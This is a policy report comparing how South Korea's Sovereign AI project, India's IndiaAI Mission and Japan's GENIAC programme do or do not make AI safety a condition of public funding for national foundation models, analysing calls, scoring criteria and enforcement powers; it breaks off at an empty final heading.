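# Safety Conditions in Government Funding of National AI Models: South Korea, India and Japan

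## National model programmes and the forms a safety condition can take

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and that people can adapt to many uses. Sachdeva's *From Proposals to Products* explains that large language models, the kind behind chatbots, are foundation models. Training adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that determine how the model responds to a user. It takes large numbers of specialised chips (GPUs) running for weeks or months, and few companies outside the United States and China can pay for it alone. Some governments have therefore set up national model programmes, which select developers and give them computing power, data or money to build models at home. South Korea, India and Japan each run one. Public money usually comes with terms, which could require a developer to test its model for safety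 or to document the results.

Governments fund these programmes partly because they fear losing access to foreign technology. India depends on foreign companies for the most advanced models and for high-end GPUs, and its government told parliament in August 2026 that it knew the risks of weak domestic capacity, according to Financial Express' *Inside India's Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance*. Days after the American company Anthropic launched its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models that year, the US government restricted their export and suspended access to both, though access was later restored. The data firm Tracxn says the episode boosted funding for national models, according to Business Standard's *Sarvam dominates Indic AI funding in 2026 with 87% share* (2026).

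Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) gives more industrial reasons. Its *Selection of 16 New Projects to support the development of AI Models* (2026) cites labour shortages, international competition and companies' difficulty securing enough computing power. Language is another reason. In NDTV's *No Misuse Of IndiaAI Support By Sarvam AI*, S. Krishnan, the top civil servant in India's IT ministry, said Indian models "need to be culture and language specific".

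"Sovereign AI" is the common label for these national model programmes. In South Korea it means homegrown models that reduce the country's reliance on foreign systems, according to The Korea Times' *LG AI Research opens K-EXAONE 2.5 API free of charge* (2026). The label usually applies to the model but not the hardware, since South Korea's teams train on American Nvidia chips and India also buys its GPUs abroad.

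The three governments differ on how homegrown a model has to be. South Korea's originality rule is a pass/fail requirement that a team train its model itself from newly initialised weights. India invited models trained on Indian datasets. Japan is looser. METI's *計算リソースについて* ("On computing resources") accepts a model trained from scratch, an existing model of any nationality that the applicant trains further at large scale, or a Japanese foundation model that the applicant fine-tunes (adjusts with a smaller round of training). These rules affect safety because a team that builds on someone else's model inherits much of the first developer's refusal training, which a team starting from new weights has to do itself.

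### The three programmes

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT runs the Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project as a knockout contest. The project began in June 2025, aims for models that reach about 95 per cent of the performance of the world's best, and lends government-owned GPUs to the teams that remain after each round, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea splits AI push into two tracks*. Five teams started. The ministry dropped two in January 2026, added the startup Motif Technologies as a replacement, and dropped Motif in August, as The Korea Times reported. LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage remain, and the ministry is due to choose two finalists in February 2027. The ministry also plans a separate programme for frontier models, the most capable kind, with 4.7 trillion won (3.5 billion dollars) from March 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's 2-track AI strategy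 casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (2026).

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) launched the IndiaAI Mission, which includes the country's model programme, in March 2024 with a budget of 10,372 crore rupees (about 104 billion rupees). The mission opened its call for foundation models on 30 January 2025, received 506 proposals by IndiaAI's count, and first selected four startups. Mint's *Centre leads Soket AI's $27 million seed round amid sovereign AI push* puts the total at 12 organisations in December 2026, whereas Deccan Chronicle's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models Under IndiaAI Mission* reports that the minister told parliament there were 20 model proposals, 12 large and 8 small. Developers get discounted GPU time, help with some other research costs and, in some cases, state investment. Three more models came out in November 2026, and over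 200 companies have shown interest in the next phase.

Japan's METI and its research funding agency, the New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization (NEDO), have run the Generative AI Accelerator Challenge (GENIAC) since February 2024. GENIAC runs in cycles of roughly half a year. The fourth supports 16 projects and should run until late January 2027. Developers rent their own computing power, and NEDO pays half the cost for large companies and two thirds for smaller ones, from a budget of about 10 billion yen. These terms come from NEDO's application guide, *「ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業／競争力ある生成 AI 基盤モデル開発（GENIAC）」の公募要領* (2026).

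### When a safety requirement counts as a condition

A safety condition is a safety requirement whose breach would lead the government to refuse, reduce or stop its support, whether chips or money. If a developer could fail a requirement without losing support, the requirement is advice, however firmly an official worded it.

A general power to cut support does not meet the test. South Korea's application guidelines let the government adjust or suspend support when its budget is short, as Second Vice Science Minister Ryu Je-myung reminded critics in October 2026. That clause could end a team's funding abruptly, but a safety failure would not trigger it.

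General law also falls outside the test in most cases. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in effect since January 2026, sets transparency, safety and accountability duties for high-risk and generative AI, according to the OECD. Such a law applies to a company whether or not it uses public GPUs, and breaking it carries the law's own penalties. It becomes a condition of support only if the programme makes support depend on compliance.

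A government can attach a safety condition at several points. The earliest is an entry requirement, which an applicant must meet before the government considers its proposal. For example, a funding office could return any application that lacks a red-teaming report on the applicant's previous model. In red-teaming, people or programs try to make a model behave harmfully so that the developer can fix the faults. Japan already uses entry requirements for other purposes. An applicant to GENIAC must be a Japanese company, university or similar body with a research base in the country.

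A scored criterion is weaker because points earned elsewhere can outweigh it. In a hypothetical contest that awards 5 of its 100 points for a plan to prevent harmful answers, a team with no plan and 80 points elsewhere would beat a team with a perfect plan and 74 points elsewhere. Unless the rules set a minimum mark, a team that fails on safety will lose its support only when scores are close. They were close in South Korea's second evaluation, where 2.4 points separated the best and worst of four teams in the expert assessment. For comparison, NEDO gives extra points to companies that pledge to raise wages, which rewards higher pay without requiring it.

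A grant duty applies after selection and is an obligation in the agreement that the developer signs. An agreement might require the developer to tell the national safety institute within three days if users find a way around the model's safeguards, and let the funder reclaim its money if the developer fails to do so. A safety institute is a public body that studies and tests the risks of AI models, and South Korea, India and Japan each have one. NEDO's rules on technology leaks show how such a duty can work. The applicant files a checklist of its protections, NEDO checks again after selection and can demand corrections, and a company that refuses to make them may face the equivalent of cancellation.

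The last form is a payment or release gate, a check that the developer must pass before the government pays the next instalment or before the model goes public. A ministry might hold back the next batch of GPUs until the safety institute has tested the model and found that it refuses requests for working malware. South Korea's elimination rounds partly resemble this, because a team must pass each one to keep its chips, but they rank teams against each other, whereas a gate would hold every team to a fixed standard.

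Release gates matter most for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. The Indian startup Sarvam AI published the weights of its 105-billion-parameter model in February 2026, according to CIOL's *Sarvam AI Defends Foreign Model Hosting, Says Token Factory Uses Private GPU*. Neither a company nor a ministry can recall downloaded copies, so any safety check a funder wants has to happen before publication.

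How much a government can withhold also depends on how it pays. South Korea owns the chips and can give them to someone else. Japan can refuse to cover its share of a bill, or demand repayment. India both subsidises computing and invests in startups. Sarvam's co-founder Pratyush Kumar says the mission gave around 20 startups a 40 per cent discount on GPUs and paid the subsidy to the cloud providers, not to Sarvam. Mint reported that the state is putting 21 million dollars into Soket AI, another of the first four startups, and that the money will convert into shares at the company's next priced funding round. The government will then own part of the company and will not be able to take back its investment the way it could stop a grant.

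Entrepreneur lists awards of 988.6 crore rupees for BharatGen, a consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, and 34.58 crore for the company Fractal Analytics. A threat to withdraw support would presumably matter more to BharatGen because its award is much larger.

A government can also fund safety research separately, without placing safety conditions on model builders. Japan does some of this through the GENIAC Prize, for which NEDO (2026) announced 800 million yen in total prize money. One area of the prize covers finding safety risks in generative AI and developing ways to reduce them. Its top three prizes total 150 million yen, compared with about 10 billion yen for the fourth cycle of model building. Such research may produce tools that every developer can use, but a company that ignored them would face no penalty under the prize scheme.

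### Four meanings of safety

Officials, companies and testers use the word "safety" for different things, and a condition about one of them may leave the rest untouched. Four meanings come up repeatedly:

- Harmful or biased output: the model insults people, repeats stereotypes, or gives dangerous advice to someone in distress. Ordinary users can meet this without looking for it.
- Fit with local norms: the model handles a country's languages, customs and political or religious sensitivities in a way that its public, or its government, accepts. Krishnan's remark about culture and language points this way.
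- Dangerous capabilities: the model gives real help to someone who wants to carry out a cyberattack or build a weapon.
- Security of the model itself: outsiders cannot steal the weights, tamper with the model or trick it into revealing private data.

A model that is polite and fluent in Hindi or Korean may still write malware on request. Dangerous capabilities are also the hardest of the four to separate from what the programmes are meant to produce, because a model that is good at finding flaws in software can help both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them. South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, named cybersecurity threats among the reasons for the new frontier programme. Soket designed its EKA-1 model for code and for agentic use, in which a model carries out multi-step tasks on its own, and tailored it to banking and cybersecurity, according to ETV Bharat's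 *IndiaAI Mission Releaseas Indigenous Foundation Models EKA-1, Dhīr 2B And Dhīr 5B* (2026).

A design choice that improves safety in one sense can weaken it in another. The Indian company ZenteiQ built its Dhīr models to run on a phone or an office server without a cloud connection, which its chief executive presents as a gain for privacy and security. This does protect the user's data, but a developer that never sees the traffic cannot notice misuse or cut off an abusive user. Open weights involve a similar trade-off, because theft of the weights is no longer a concern but anyone with the skill can train away the model's refusals.

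NEDO's leak rules relate to the fourth meaning because they restrict which employees and partners can access a project's core technology. However, they are meant to keep valuable know-how from leaving the company and do not concern how the model behaves.

### What each kind of evidence can show

A published call shows what a government asked of applicants, but not whether anyone enforced the request. Developers may have safety duties even if the call does not mention safety, because the agreement that follows may contain some and may not be public.

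After the second South Korean evaluation, the ministry said that LG AI Research's model had rated highly for reliability and risk management, The Korea Times reported. Risk management therefore earned some credit, but the ministry did not publish individual rankings, and it is unclear from its remark whether a poor mark would have eliminated a team. Motif, the one team eliminated, lost ground on usability and applicability, according to Ryu.

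The developer's technical report describes how the company built the model and how the model performed, but it covers only what the company chose to measure and disclose. If it contains no safety results, the company may have run no safety tests or may have kept the results to itself.

Tests are the safety condition that examines the model most directly. For example, the NIA benchmark, the test set of South Korea's National Information Society Agency, includes safety among its fields. A test shows how one version of a model behaved on one set of prompts, and versions change quickly. LG trained its second-round contest model further to build K-EXAONE 2.5, which it opened to developers in November 2026. The company claims a gain of more than 70 per cent across 24 performance benchmarks in eight weeks, according to The Korea Times. Safety results for the earlier version would not necessarily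 hold for the new one.

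## What Japan's GENIAC calls ask of applicants on safety

NEDO's application guidelines for the third and fourth cycles of GENIAC set no conditions on how a model behaves. Reviewers judge a proposal on its novelty, its target performance, the team's record and its route to commercial use, and no criterion covers harmful output, misuse or red-teaming. Neither set of guidelines mentions Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) or the AI Guidelines for Business, the government's voluntary code for companies that develop, provide or use AI. METI and NEDO fund safety work through a prize contest and a research project, but a developer can receive GENIAC money without taking part in either.

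### The calls before 2025

NEDO and METI held three calls before the third cycle, in November 2023, February 2024 and July 2024. Risk was part of the argument for the programme from the beginning. According to METI's *Call for Applicants Starts for Supporting the Development of Generative AI Foundation* (2023), companies that can build foundation models have a basis for managing the risks of generative AI while they innovate.

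The terms in that announcement covered only computing and funding. NEDO would buy computing in bulk from Google Cloud, pay a fixed amount for smaller companies and half the cost for large ones, and have experts pick the proposals that looked most competitive and most useful to the wider economy. METI left the detailed criteria to NEDO's guidelines, so the announcement does not show whether the first applicants had to answer a question about safety.

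Speed mattered to METI. Its *競争力ある生成AI基盤モデルの開発に係る事前調査について* (2023), a notice inviting companies to a survey ahead of the first call, cites the view of the government's AI Strategy Council that Japan should build up its own research and development capability as fast as possible. The programme took applications again from 16 February to 18 March 2024, when development in the first cycle had only just begun, so Cycle 1 seems to have drawn on two calls.

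*日本のAI産業競争力確保とAIセーフティ* ("Securing the competitiveness of Japan's AI industry, and AI safety"), a slide deck that METI official 鶴岡 (2025) presented in October 2025, lists the aims of these early cycles. Cycle 1 was meant to build basic skill in developing large language models. More than 300 people gained experience in this work, and METI gave priority to teams that would publish their know-how. Cycle 2, from October 2024 to April 2025, moved on to models that handle images and sound, cheaper operation, and models for particular industries. Safety is not among the aims of either cycle, though the review criteria may still have included it. The firm evidence on what applicants had to show comes from Cycles 3 and 4.

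At first, NEDO also treated the governance of AI development as something for developers to learn about from one another. Its specification for the contractor that supported GENIAC until March 2025 required the contractor to collect and organise best practice in governing generative AI development and to run a community for the funded companies. These duties applied to the contractor and carried no penalty for developers with poor governance.

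### What reviewers score

METI's officials review each proposal first, then NEDO reviews it, and a committee inside NEDO makes the final choice. The reviews are closed to the public, although in Cycle 4 NEDO tells rejected applicants why they failed. The table sorts the requirements in the two most recent sets of guidelines by the form they take.

| Form | Cycle 3 (call of March 2025) | Cycle 4 (call of January 2026) |
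|---|---|---|
| Entry requirement | Technical ability, sound finances, a main development base in Japan and a long-term commitment to building models there | Technical ability, sound finances and a research base in Japan |
| Mandatory criterion | Fit with the programme's aims; no infringement of intellectual property in data or existing models | The same |
| Scored criterion | Novelty, target performance, feasibility, team record, openness, market size, route to use | The same list, with more on trials with users |
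| Extra points | Pledges to raise wages; certificates for good employers | The same, plus trials with users, and more again for trials abroad |
| Duty after selection | Yearly reports on commercialisation for five years; compliance with export controls | The same, plus enforceable measures against technology leaks |
| Any of these on model behaviour | None | None |

Reviewers treat only one criterion as mandatory. An applicant must show that its project fits the programme's aims and that it will not infringe intellectual property in its training data or in the models it builds on. NEDO elsewhere lists intellectual property infringement as one of three prominent risks of generative AI, alongside hallucination (plausible but false answers) and the spread of false information. Of these three risks, the GENIAC criteria cover only infringement. The guidelines contain no equivalent test for a model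 that invents medical advice, for example.

Much of the rest of the assessment depends on target performance. Applicants must set quantitative goals, such as benchmark scores, and reviewers consider whether the goals are ambitious for the subsidy requested. A developer could include a safety benchmark among its goals, and a reviewer might like it, but the criteria would not reward this more than another goal in mathematics or coding.

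Companies that took part in earlier cycles also face a review of what they achieved. The published evidence on those achievements is about performance. When NEDO described GENIAC's achievements in 2025, it cited METI's evaluation results for each funded company and models that matched the world's best.

The reviewers also want a concrete plan for computing power. For Cycle 3, METI required applicants to arrange their own supply with a provider and report the type and quantity of chips, the rental period, the price and the state of negotiations. It kept these rules for Cycle 4. The subsidy mainly pays for computing, so this level of detail is understandable, but it also shows that the ministry is willing to ask small companies for precise paperwork before selecting them.

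### Trials with users

The biggest change between the two cycles concerns trials of the model by outside users. In Cycle 3, METI treated such a trial as evidence of a clearer path to real use. Applicants who did not plan one could still win, but reviewers would put more weight on novelty and target performance. In Cycle 4, a trial with users earned extra points, and a trial with a company based overseas earned more.

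NEDO defines these trials in terms of how useful the model is. The developer supplies its model free of charge to a company or to individuals and collects usage data and feedback. The suggested measures are hours of work saved, gains in accuracy, user satisfaction and ease of work. None measures harmful or biased output, although a poor accuracy score would reveal some dangerous mistakes. A startup that wanted to test a chatbot at a hospital's reception desk would earn points for naming the hospital and estimating the hours saved, but testing how the chatbot replies to a patient in distress would earn no points under any named criterion.

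The subsidy also covers the computing needed to run the model during the trial, so public money pays to give users access to it with no requirement that an outside body check it first. The hospital in this example might insist on its own checks, and the developer might run some voluntarily, but NEDO's guidelines require neither.

In Cycle 3, NEDO also gave applicants credit for openness, including whether they would publish details of their development, open up their model and code, and describe their datasets. Publication was not compulsory, but a developer could gain points by releasing weights, which cannot be recalled, and the guidelines contained no safety check for the release. In Cycle 4, NEDO narrowed the criterion to know-how and the results of user trials, and added that it does not necessarily expect developers to publish models, source code or datasets. This removed a reward for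 releasing weights, though nothing in the text suggests that safety was the reason.

Developers who want to test for safety can probably charge some of the cost to GENIAC. The eligible computing includes in-house trials of the model, which could plausibly include red-teaming. In Cycle 4, small and medium-sized companies can also claim for outsourced work, whereas large companies can claim outsourcing only for preparing data. A startup might therefore recover two thirds of the cost of an outside red team, while a large company would have to pay the full cost itself. Within limits, NEDO also pays the full cost of joint research with universities and similar institutions, which could include a safety study. The guidelines mention none of these uses, so a developer would have to propose them and get NEDO's agreement.

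### The duties NEDO does enforce

NEDO has strong enforcement powers in other areas. If an applicant submits false information that harms the project, NEDO can cancel the grant back to its first day and reclaim the money with a surcharge. A developer can also lose its grant for breaching export controls. Researchers who fabricate or plagiarise results are banned from NEDO's programmes for two to ten years. Cycle 3 even had a sanction for companies that received extra points for pledging wage rises and then broke the pledge. They had to explain themselves to NEDO and tell the public, unless the reason was unavoidable.

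The rules on technology leaks show how quickly NEDO can turn a request into a condition. The Cycle 3 guidelines of March 2025 included a checklist on information management, but said only that NEDO might ask selected companies to cooperate on preventing leaks. Ten months later, the Cycle 4 guidelines backed the checklist with the threat of cancellation. They also told companies to try to retain employees who handle core technology and to obtain confidentiality pledges from those who leave.

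NEDO could handle model safety in the same way. A safety checklist might cover who tests the model before a trial with users and what the developer will do about a serious failure. Such a requirement would be easy to write but harder to check, because an official can read a confidentiality agreement but needs technical help to judge a red-teaming report. AISI would be the natural source of that help.

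Besides following the guidelines, recipients must comply with NEDO's grant rules and administrative manual, and METI's research and development plan sets out the work in more detail. NEDO can also attach conditions when it selects a project, such as changes to the budget or team. Any of these could include a safety requirement, so the finding is more certain for the scored criteria than for duties that begin after selection.

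### The safety theme of GENIAC-PRIZE

NEDO launched the safety theme of GENIAC-PRIZE on 9 May 2025, one day after applications for Cycle 3 closed. NEDO's rules give examples of risks that entrants could try to reduce: biased or discriminatory output, hallucination, models whose decisions nobody can explain, and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data. Entrants could also build safety benchmarks or tools to identify AI-generated content.

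Any Japanese company, university or other incorporated body could enter, as many times as it liked, and could build on a foreign model. Entrants had to demonstrate a prototype, not just an idea, in the trial round. In the final round they had to supply a working product, the results of their own evaluation and an account of the remaining weaknesses, including any new risks the product created. The judges would then operate the product themselves or direct the entrant in operating it. The eight judges included a researcher from AISI, two academics from the National Institute of Informatics, a lawyer and several people from industry.

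This is a more demanding safety test than the one NEDO sets for foundation models. A company that entered a hallucination filter had to prove to the judges that it worked, but a company applying for computing power to train the underlying model did not have to report how often the model hallucinated.

NEDO's *GENIAC PRIZE* (2026), a flyer for the award ceremony, lists prizes of 70 million, 50 million and 30 million yen for first, second and third place. Highly rated entrants in the trial round received at least 5 million yen each, and judges could add special prizes. NEDO set aside a little over 200 million yen for the safety theme, roughly a quarter of the contest's total. The other themes were AI agents for industry and tools for government work such as examining patents.

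NEDO set conditions on these prizes that it did not set for model building. An entrant who won money in the trial round had to go on to the final round or, as a rule, repay it. NEDO could also withhold the main prizes if no entry reached the required score. Its rules made entries public by default, but an entrant could ask to keep commercially sensitive parts private.

NEDO announced the results of the trial round on 9 October 2025 and held the award ceremony on 24 March 2026. METI's *NEDO懸賞金活用型プログラム「GENIAC-PRIZE」の受賞者を発表しました* (2026) lists the winners. METI and NEDO plan to repeat the contest, and in December 2025 NEDO began looking for a contractor to run GENIAC-PRIZE 2026.

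The rules do not require companies with GENIAC computing support to enter or to use what the winners build. Applicants for Cycle 4 could not have built the winning methods into their proposals, because applications closed on 19 March 2026, five days before the ceremony. NEDO could still ask funded teams to try the methods later in the cycle, and could refer to them in the next call.

### Research on a shared base for safety evaluation

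NEDO also commissioned research on how to evaluate the safety of AI systems. NEDO, the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), the companies Citadel AI and Corpy & Co., and the University of the Ryukyus published the main results in May 2026. Their announcement on PR Times, *An AI Safety Foundation to Support Safe Collaboration Between Humans and AI* (2026), describes the results as a common foundation for companies that develop or introduce AI systems.

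AIST wrote quality guidelines for models that take images and text as input and respond in text. The guidelines define four levels of ability to connect the content of images and text, and a developer decides which level its product needs before choosing which checks to run. Worked examples include diagnosing infrastructure damage from photographs and moderating social media content.

Citadel AI produced a practical guide to deploying generative AI, based on interviews with over 20 companies, according to AI News NQ Analysis' *Report on the Results of the NEDO Project* (2026). It also released a chatbot that helps foreigners and others who may struggle with official language find local government information, and shows its sources.

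Corpy's contribution is the easiest to imagine as a condition of funding. The company wrote a protocol for analysis, testing and reporting that follows ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. It tried the protocol, including red-teaming, on a customer support system whose model can read images. NEDO could ask a GENIAC developer to complete the same three phases before a trial with users, with Corpy's protocol as a template.

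Other parts of the project are less closely related to developing foundation models. AIST and the University of the Ryukyus studied what should happen when a doctor and an AI system disagree about a medical image, and found that people may misjudge the AI's accuracy even when they have the final say. AIST also built a dataset for testing systems that monitor people in care, covering falls, stumbles and other events that are hard to record in real homes.

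Most of this work is about harmful errors in systems that people use at home or at work. Much less of it covers dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can help someone plan a cyberattack. A GENIAC developer that followed every document would learn a lot about reliability but little about deliberate misuse, apart from what it found through red-teaming.

The announcement does not mention GENIAC, and it presents the guidelines as voluntary and intended for wide adoption by companies. It came out on 28 May 2026, when NEDO had finished or nearly finished reviewing the Cycle 4 proposals. METI announced the 16 selected projects a week later. As with the prize, any link between the guidelines and funded developers would have to come through the agreements or a later call.

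### How METI relates competitiveness to safety

METI has argued since 2023 that building models in Japan helps the country control the risks of AI. It sought 370 million yen for a related fiscal 2024 budget line, *生成AIに係る情報処理基盤産業振興事業*, reasoning that spreading AI with proper regard for its risks requires understanding how foundation models work, and that this requires building some in Japan. The ministry planned to narrow the recipients in stages until only globally competitive developers kept their support, but the request contains no equivalent test for safety.

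The argument has some force, because a team that trains a model from scratch knows what data went into it and can retrain it after finding a fault, while a company that rents a foreign model over the internet can do neither. But the argument concerns only what a developer could do, and GENIAC's reviewers do not look for evidence that the applicant does it. It also applies less well to developers who further train a foreign model, as GENIAC permits.

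In the October 2025 slides, 鶴岡 begins with Japan's digital deficit, the gap between what it pays abroad for digital services and what it earns from them. The deficit reached 6.7 trillion yen in 2024, and heavy reliance on foreign AI would widen it. GENIAC is the response to that problem. Safety comes later in the presentation, with Japan's AI law, the AI Guidelines for Business, AISI and AIST's research. Within GENIAC itself, safety appears only in the prize theme. The last slide states the ministry's aim to combine innovation with a response to risk and to make Japan the easiest country in which to develop and use AI.

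Under the AI Guidelines for Business, developers should train on suitable data, set clear policies for safe use and give relevant information to the people affected. The slides describe these steps as voluntary. METI's role in safety is to support AISI, mainly through technical help from national laboratories.

鶴岡 works in METI's AI Industry Strategy Office, which also handles the computing support for Cycle 4, and is one of the four contacts named in the notice to applicants. A gap between departments therefore does not explain why safety is kept out of the funding terms, and the slides give no reason. One possible reason is fairness, since a safety condition would bind subsidised companies but not their unsubsidised rivals. However, NEDO already accepts that imbalance in its rules on technology leaks, so fairness cannot be a complete objection.

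Another possible reason is that many GENIAC models are small or specialised, and a safety review might not be worth the effort in a six-month project. This reason was probably most persuasive in the early cycles. Cycle 4 caps a single project's budget only at the limit for the whole call, and a team that trains a model from scratch and tests it with users can ask for up to a year. These terms allow larger and more capable models, but NEDO did not add a safety check for the longer projects. An outside expert committee must approve the extra time, and NEDO could conveniently ask for a safety check at that stage.

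GENIAC also expanded into robotics in 2026. METI's *Selection of Nine R&D Themes* (2026) announced two projects, lasting up to three years, to build foundation models that directly control machines such as self-driving vehicles on public roads, drones and autonomous ships. The ministry justified the projects by citing labour shortages and economic security, and the announcement includes no safety terms. These models could injure people even without misuse, so existing rules on vehicles and aircraft would presumably apply whatever the grant's conditions.

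## What India's call for foundation models asks on safety

India, unlike Japan, made ethics one of the criteria for judging proposals. The call of 30 January 2025 required applicants to commit to fairness, comply with data protection law and include a section on ethics and regulation in their proposals. IndiaAI, the division of the IT ministry's Digital India Corporation that runs the mission, did not say how much weight these commitments would carry. It named no safety test, technical standard or report that developers had to deliver, and it asked nothing about dangerous capabilities such as help with cyberattacks. The government was more specific about its own rights in the models, which include a permanent licence.

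### The wording of the call

The newspaper Janmabhumi reprinted the call in English. The reprint looks reliable because its funding clause matches the passage quoted in Outlook Business' *Govt May Take Equity Stake In AI model Makers*, and its selection steps match those in IndiaAI's notice for applicants, *Information webinar on Call for Proposals for India's Foundation AI Models*.

The call's strongest wording on safety is that models should incorporate "robust mechanisms for bias mitigation, fairness, and ethical AI principles". This is one of the call's objectives, listed alongside training on diverse Indian datasets and tackling problems in fields such as healthcare and farming. IndiaAI did not define a robust mechanism or require applicants to have one in order to apply. An objective can still become binding if the funding agreement repeats it, as presumably happened with the government's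 licence, which appears in the same list.

IndiaAI then set out seven parameters for judging proposals.

| Parameter | What reviewers considered | Bearing on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Capability of the team | Expertise, track record, mix of skills, experience of building models | None named |
| Approach and strategy | Training method, quality and diversity of data, cost, plan to maintain and evaluate the model | Evaluation, with no subject specified |
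| Timelines and milestones | Fast but realistic dates, clear points for checking progress | None named |
| Use case development | Creativity, feasibility and scale of uses that address social problems | None named |
| Ethical considerations | Commitment to fairness, inclusivity and less bias; data protection, security and ethical AI guidelines; compliance with the law | Bias, privacy and security |
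| Scalability and sustainability | Industry benchmarks and best practice for performance, growth across industries, long-term upkeep | Fairness and robustness, as part of performance |
| Financial viability | Budget, co-funding, cost-effectiveness | None named |

The call sets no weights or minimum marks for these parameters. "Ethical considerations" comes closest to a scored criterion, although the panel may have judged proposals without awarding points. Either way, reviewers could let a strong team through with a thin ethics section, or reject a proposal over ethics if they thought the problem serious enough.

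The most concrete requirement in the ethics parameter is that applicants comply with the Digital Personal Data Protection (DPDP) Act and the Information Technology Act, India's main law on online services and computer crime. Both laws bind every company anyway, but IndiaAI made compliance part of the evaluation, which gave reviewers grounds to reject a team that planned to train on personal data unlawfully. The call does not state that a breach after selection would end support, so this requirement alone is not a safety condition.

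The reference to "ethical AI guidelines" is much looser, because IndiaAI did not name any. The ministry published its India AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025, after announcing the first 12 winners, so reviewers cannot have used them to judge those proposals. An applicant in February 2025 could have cited an international code, a company policy or a set of principles written for the proposal.

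The call required one safety document, a section in each proposal describing measures for fairness, transparency and privacy. Applicants wrote this section before they trained the model, so it could describe only their plans. IndiaAI asked for benchmarks and best practice on performance, but not for red-teaming results, a list of known failures or a safety report at release.

Of the four meanings of safety, the call covers biased output and, through Indian data, fit with local norms. It mentions security in a single word. A team proposing a coding model would have had to explain how it would reduce bias, but not how the model would respond to a request for ransomware.

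IndiaAI's notice for its applicants' webinar on 11 February 2025 lists six parameters: team capability, approach, timelines, use cases, scalability and financial viability. It may have omitted ethics only for brevity, since the proposal format still required the ethics section. But a founder who relied on the notice would not have prepared for the ethics parameter, which covers fairness and the law.

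### Selection from 506 proposals

IndiaAI reviewed proposals in monthly batches, first come, first served. It planned to stop after six months, or sooner if it had selected enough proposals. Shortlisted applicants gave a detailed presentation, and winners then signed funding or investment agreements.

Officials described the reviewers in different ways, but none of the descriptions mentions safety specialists. IndiaAI's notice mentions a panel of its own experts. The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told reporters that a technical and legal committee would assess the proposals, using a process like the one for India's semiconductor programme, according to Daily Excelsior. Lawyers on that committee could have checked compliance with data protection law. About a month later the ministry was setting up a "high-level technical committee", according to Inc42's *Govt Receives 67 Proposals For Building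 AI Foundational Model*. The selection process in the call also gives no role to the national AI safety institute, which the ministry announced on the same day as the call in MeitY's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025).

Applicants sent 67 proposals in the first phase and 120 in the second, according to Inc42's *Govt To 'Pause' Proposals For Building AI Foundational Models Post April 22*. With a total of 506, that leaves more than 300 for the third phase, whose deadline IndiaAI extended from 15 April to 22 April and then to 30 April. The panel worked in batches, so it probably never compared all the proposals with one another. The effect of a weak ethics section may therefore have depended on the month a team applied.

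The government chose Sarvam AI on 26 April 2025, four days before the last deadline. *IndiaAI Mission selects three new start-ups for building India's own foundation model* describes the award as support for a 120-billion-parameter open-source model to improve governance and access to public services, with uses such as "2047: Citizen Connect". Sarvam had already built models of 2 billion and 24 billion parameters. It later released the 105-billion-parameter model, and the ministry is still supporting the company as it works towards a trillion parameters.

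Soket AI, Gnani AI and Gan AI made up the rest of the first cohort. Soket proposed a large multilingual text model, while Gnani and Gan AI worked on speech. Gan AI has since renamed itself Chariot. It launched its Chariot-1 models under the mission in November 2026, according to IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026).

Eight more organisations followed in September 2025. A note from PIB, the government's press office, lists them as Avataar AI, BharatGen, Fractal Analytics, Tech Mahindra, ZenteiQ, GenLoop, Intellihealth and Shodh AI. Their projects and awards vary widely. Intellihealth proposed a model that reads brain signals to screen for neurological disorders, and Shodh AI proposed one to help discover new materials. Tech Mahindra received 1.06 crore rupees, according to Entrepreneur, while BharatGen's award was more than 900 times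 larger. A safety requirement suited to BharatGen, which plans models of up to a trillion parameters, could cost Tech Mahindra more than its whole award.

The 20 proposals that Vaishnaw reported to parliament in July 2026 outnumber the 12 organisations in these two cohorts. The junior IT minister, Jitin Prasada, counted 12 of the proposals as large multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text, according to Asianet Newsable's *IndiaAI Mission*. The launched models he gave as examples all came from the 12 organisations in the PIB note, so his reply does not explain the gap. Some organisations may be counted more than once, since GenLoop alone is building three models. By July 2026 the mission had supported 237 projects of all kinds with about 9.3 million hours of GPU time, according to ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026).

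### The reasons officials gave

Officials explained their choices mostly in terms of usefulness, Indian data and technical ability. Abhishek Singh, then head of IndiaAI, said that funding would depend on how a team approached a problem, and that models had to address challenges across sectors and train on data from an Indian context (Outlook Business, *AI Models Seeking Govt Funding Must Address Sector Specific Problems*). Outlook Business' *IndiaAI Mission* lists the key criteria as scalability, feasibility and practicality.

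The award announcements follow the same pattern, describing what each winner will build and for whom. Swarajya's *India launches eight foundational AI model projects across key sectors*, for example, lists avatars for agriculture and healthcare and a reasoning model for medical problems. Sachdeva likewise describes the process as a way to find organisations with technical capacity and strategic alignment. CoRover.ai and Ola's Krutrim applied in the first phase but are not among the 12 winners, and the announcements do not compare their proposals with the successful ones. Reviewers may have marked some applicants down over ethics, but the government did not present safety as a reason for choosing any winner.

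GenLoop is a partial exception because one of its three models, Kavach, has a safety purpose. Kavach is a guard model, which checks users' requests to another model and that model's answers, and can block harmful content. Jain and Thakur, policy staff at the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser, which advises the government on science, list it with GenLoop's project for all 22 of India's scheduled languages, which the constitution recognises. A filter trained mostly on English would probably miss much of the abuse that users write in Hindi or Tamil, so Kavach could help every developer in the programme, though the call does not require any of them to use it.

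### What the state asked for in return

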